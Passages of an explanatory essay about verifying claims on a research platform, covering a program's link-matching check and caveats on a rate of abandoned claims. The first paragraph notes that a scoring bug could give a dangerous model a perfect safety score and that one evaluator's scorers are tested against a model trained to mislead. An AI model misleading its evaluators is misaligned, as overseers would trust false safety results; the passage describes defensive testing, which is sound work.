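The author's program also had to classify the original nine links correctly before it could judge the rest. Its first version failed because it compared a shortened identifier with full ones and found no matches. Without this check, the author would have reported 0 of 79. The verdict would have been the same, but the same mistake in a safety test could give a dangerous model a perfect score. Northgate's scorers have to pass a similar check using the model trained to mislead.

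The case is weak evidence that people will give up claims they care about. Lei Zhenbing, one of the two researchers, founded the platform and is behind the agent that made the claim. The author settled some of the terms after seeing part of the data. The clause also did not allow for statistical uncertainty, although this probably made no difference because 11.4 per cent is so far below the limit. Lei and Lei acknowledge all of this and describe the rate as something to track, not an established measure.

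More cases would not solve another problem with the rate, which is that it counts only claims that have ended. An author who ignores a triggered clause and carries on as before does not lower it. Three other claims on the platform ended in the same period after challenges from opponents. If those were the only others, the rate was 25 per cent, but that does not show whether anyone had broken a commitment. A more useful figure would be the share of triggered clauses that authors carried out. Calculating it would require a public list of commitments and an adjudicator for each one, because an author who ignores a clause is unlikely to report that it was triggered.
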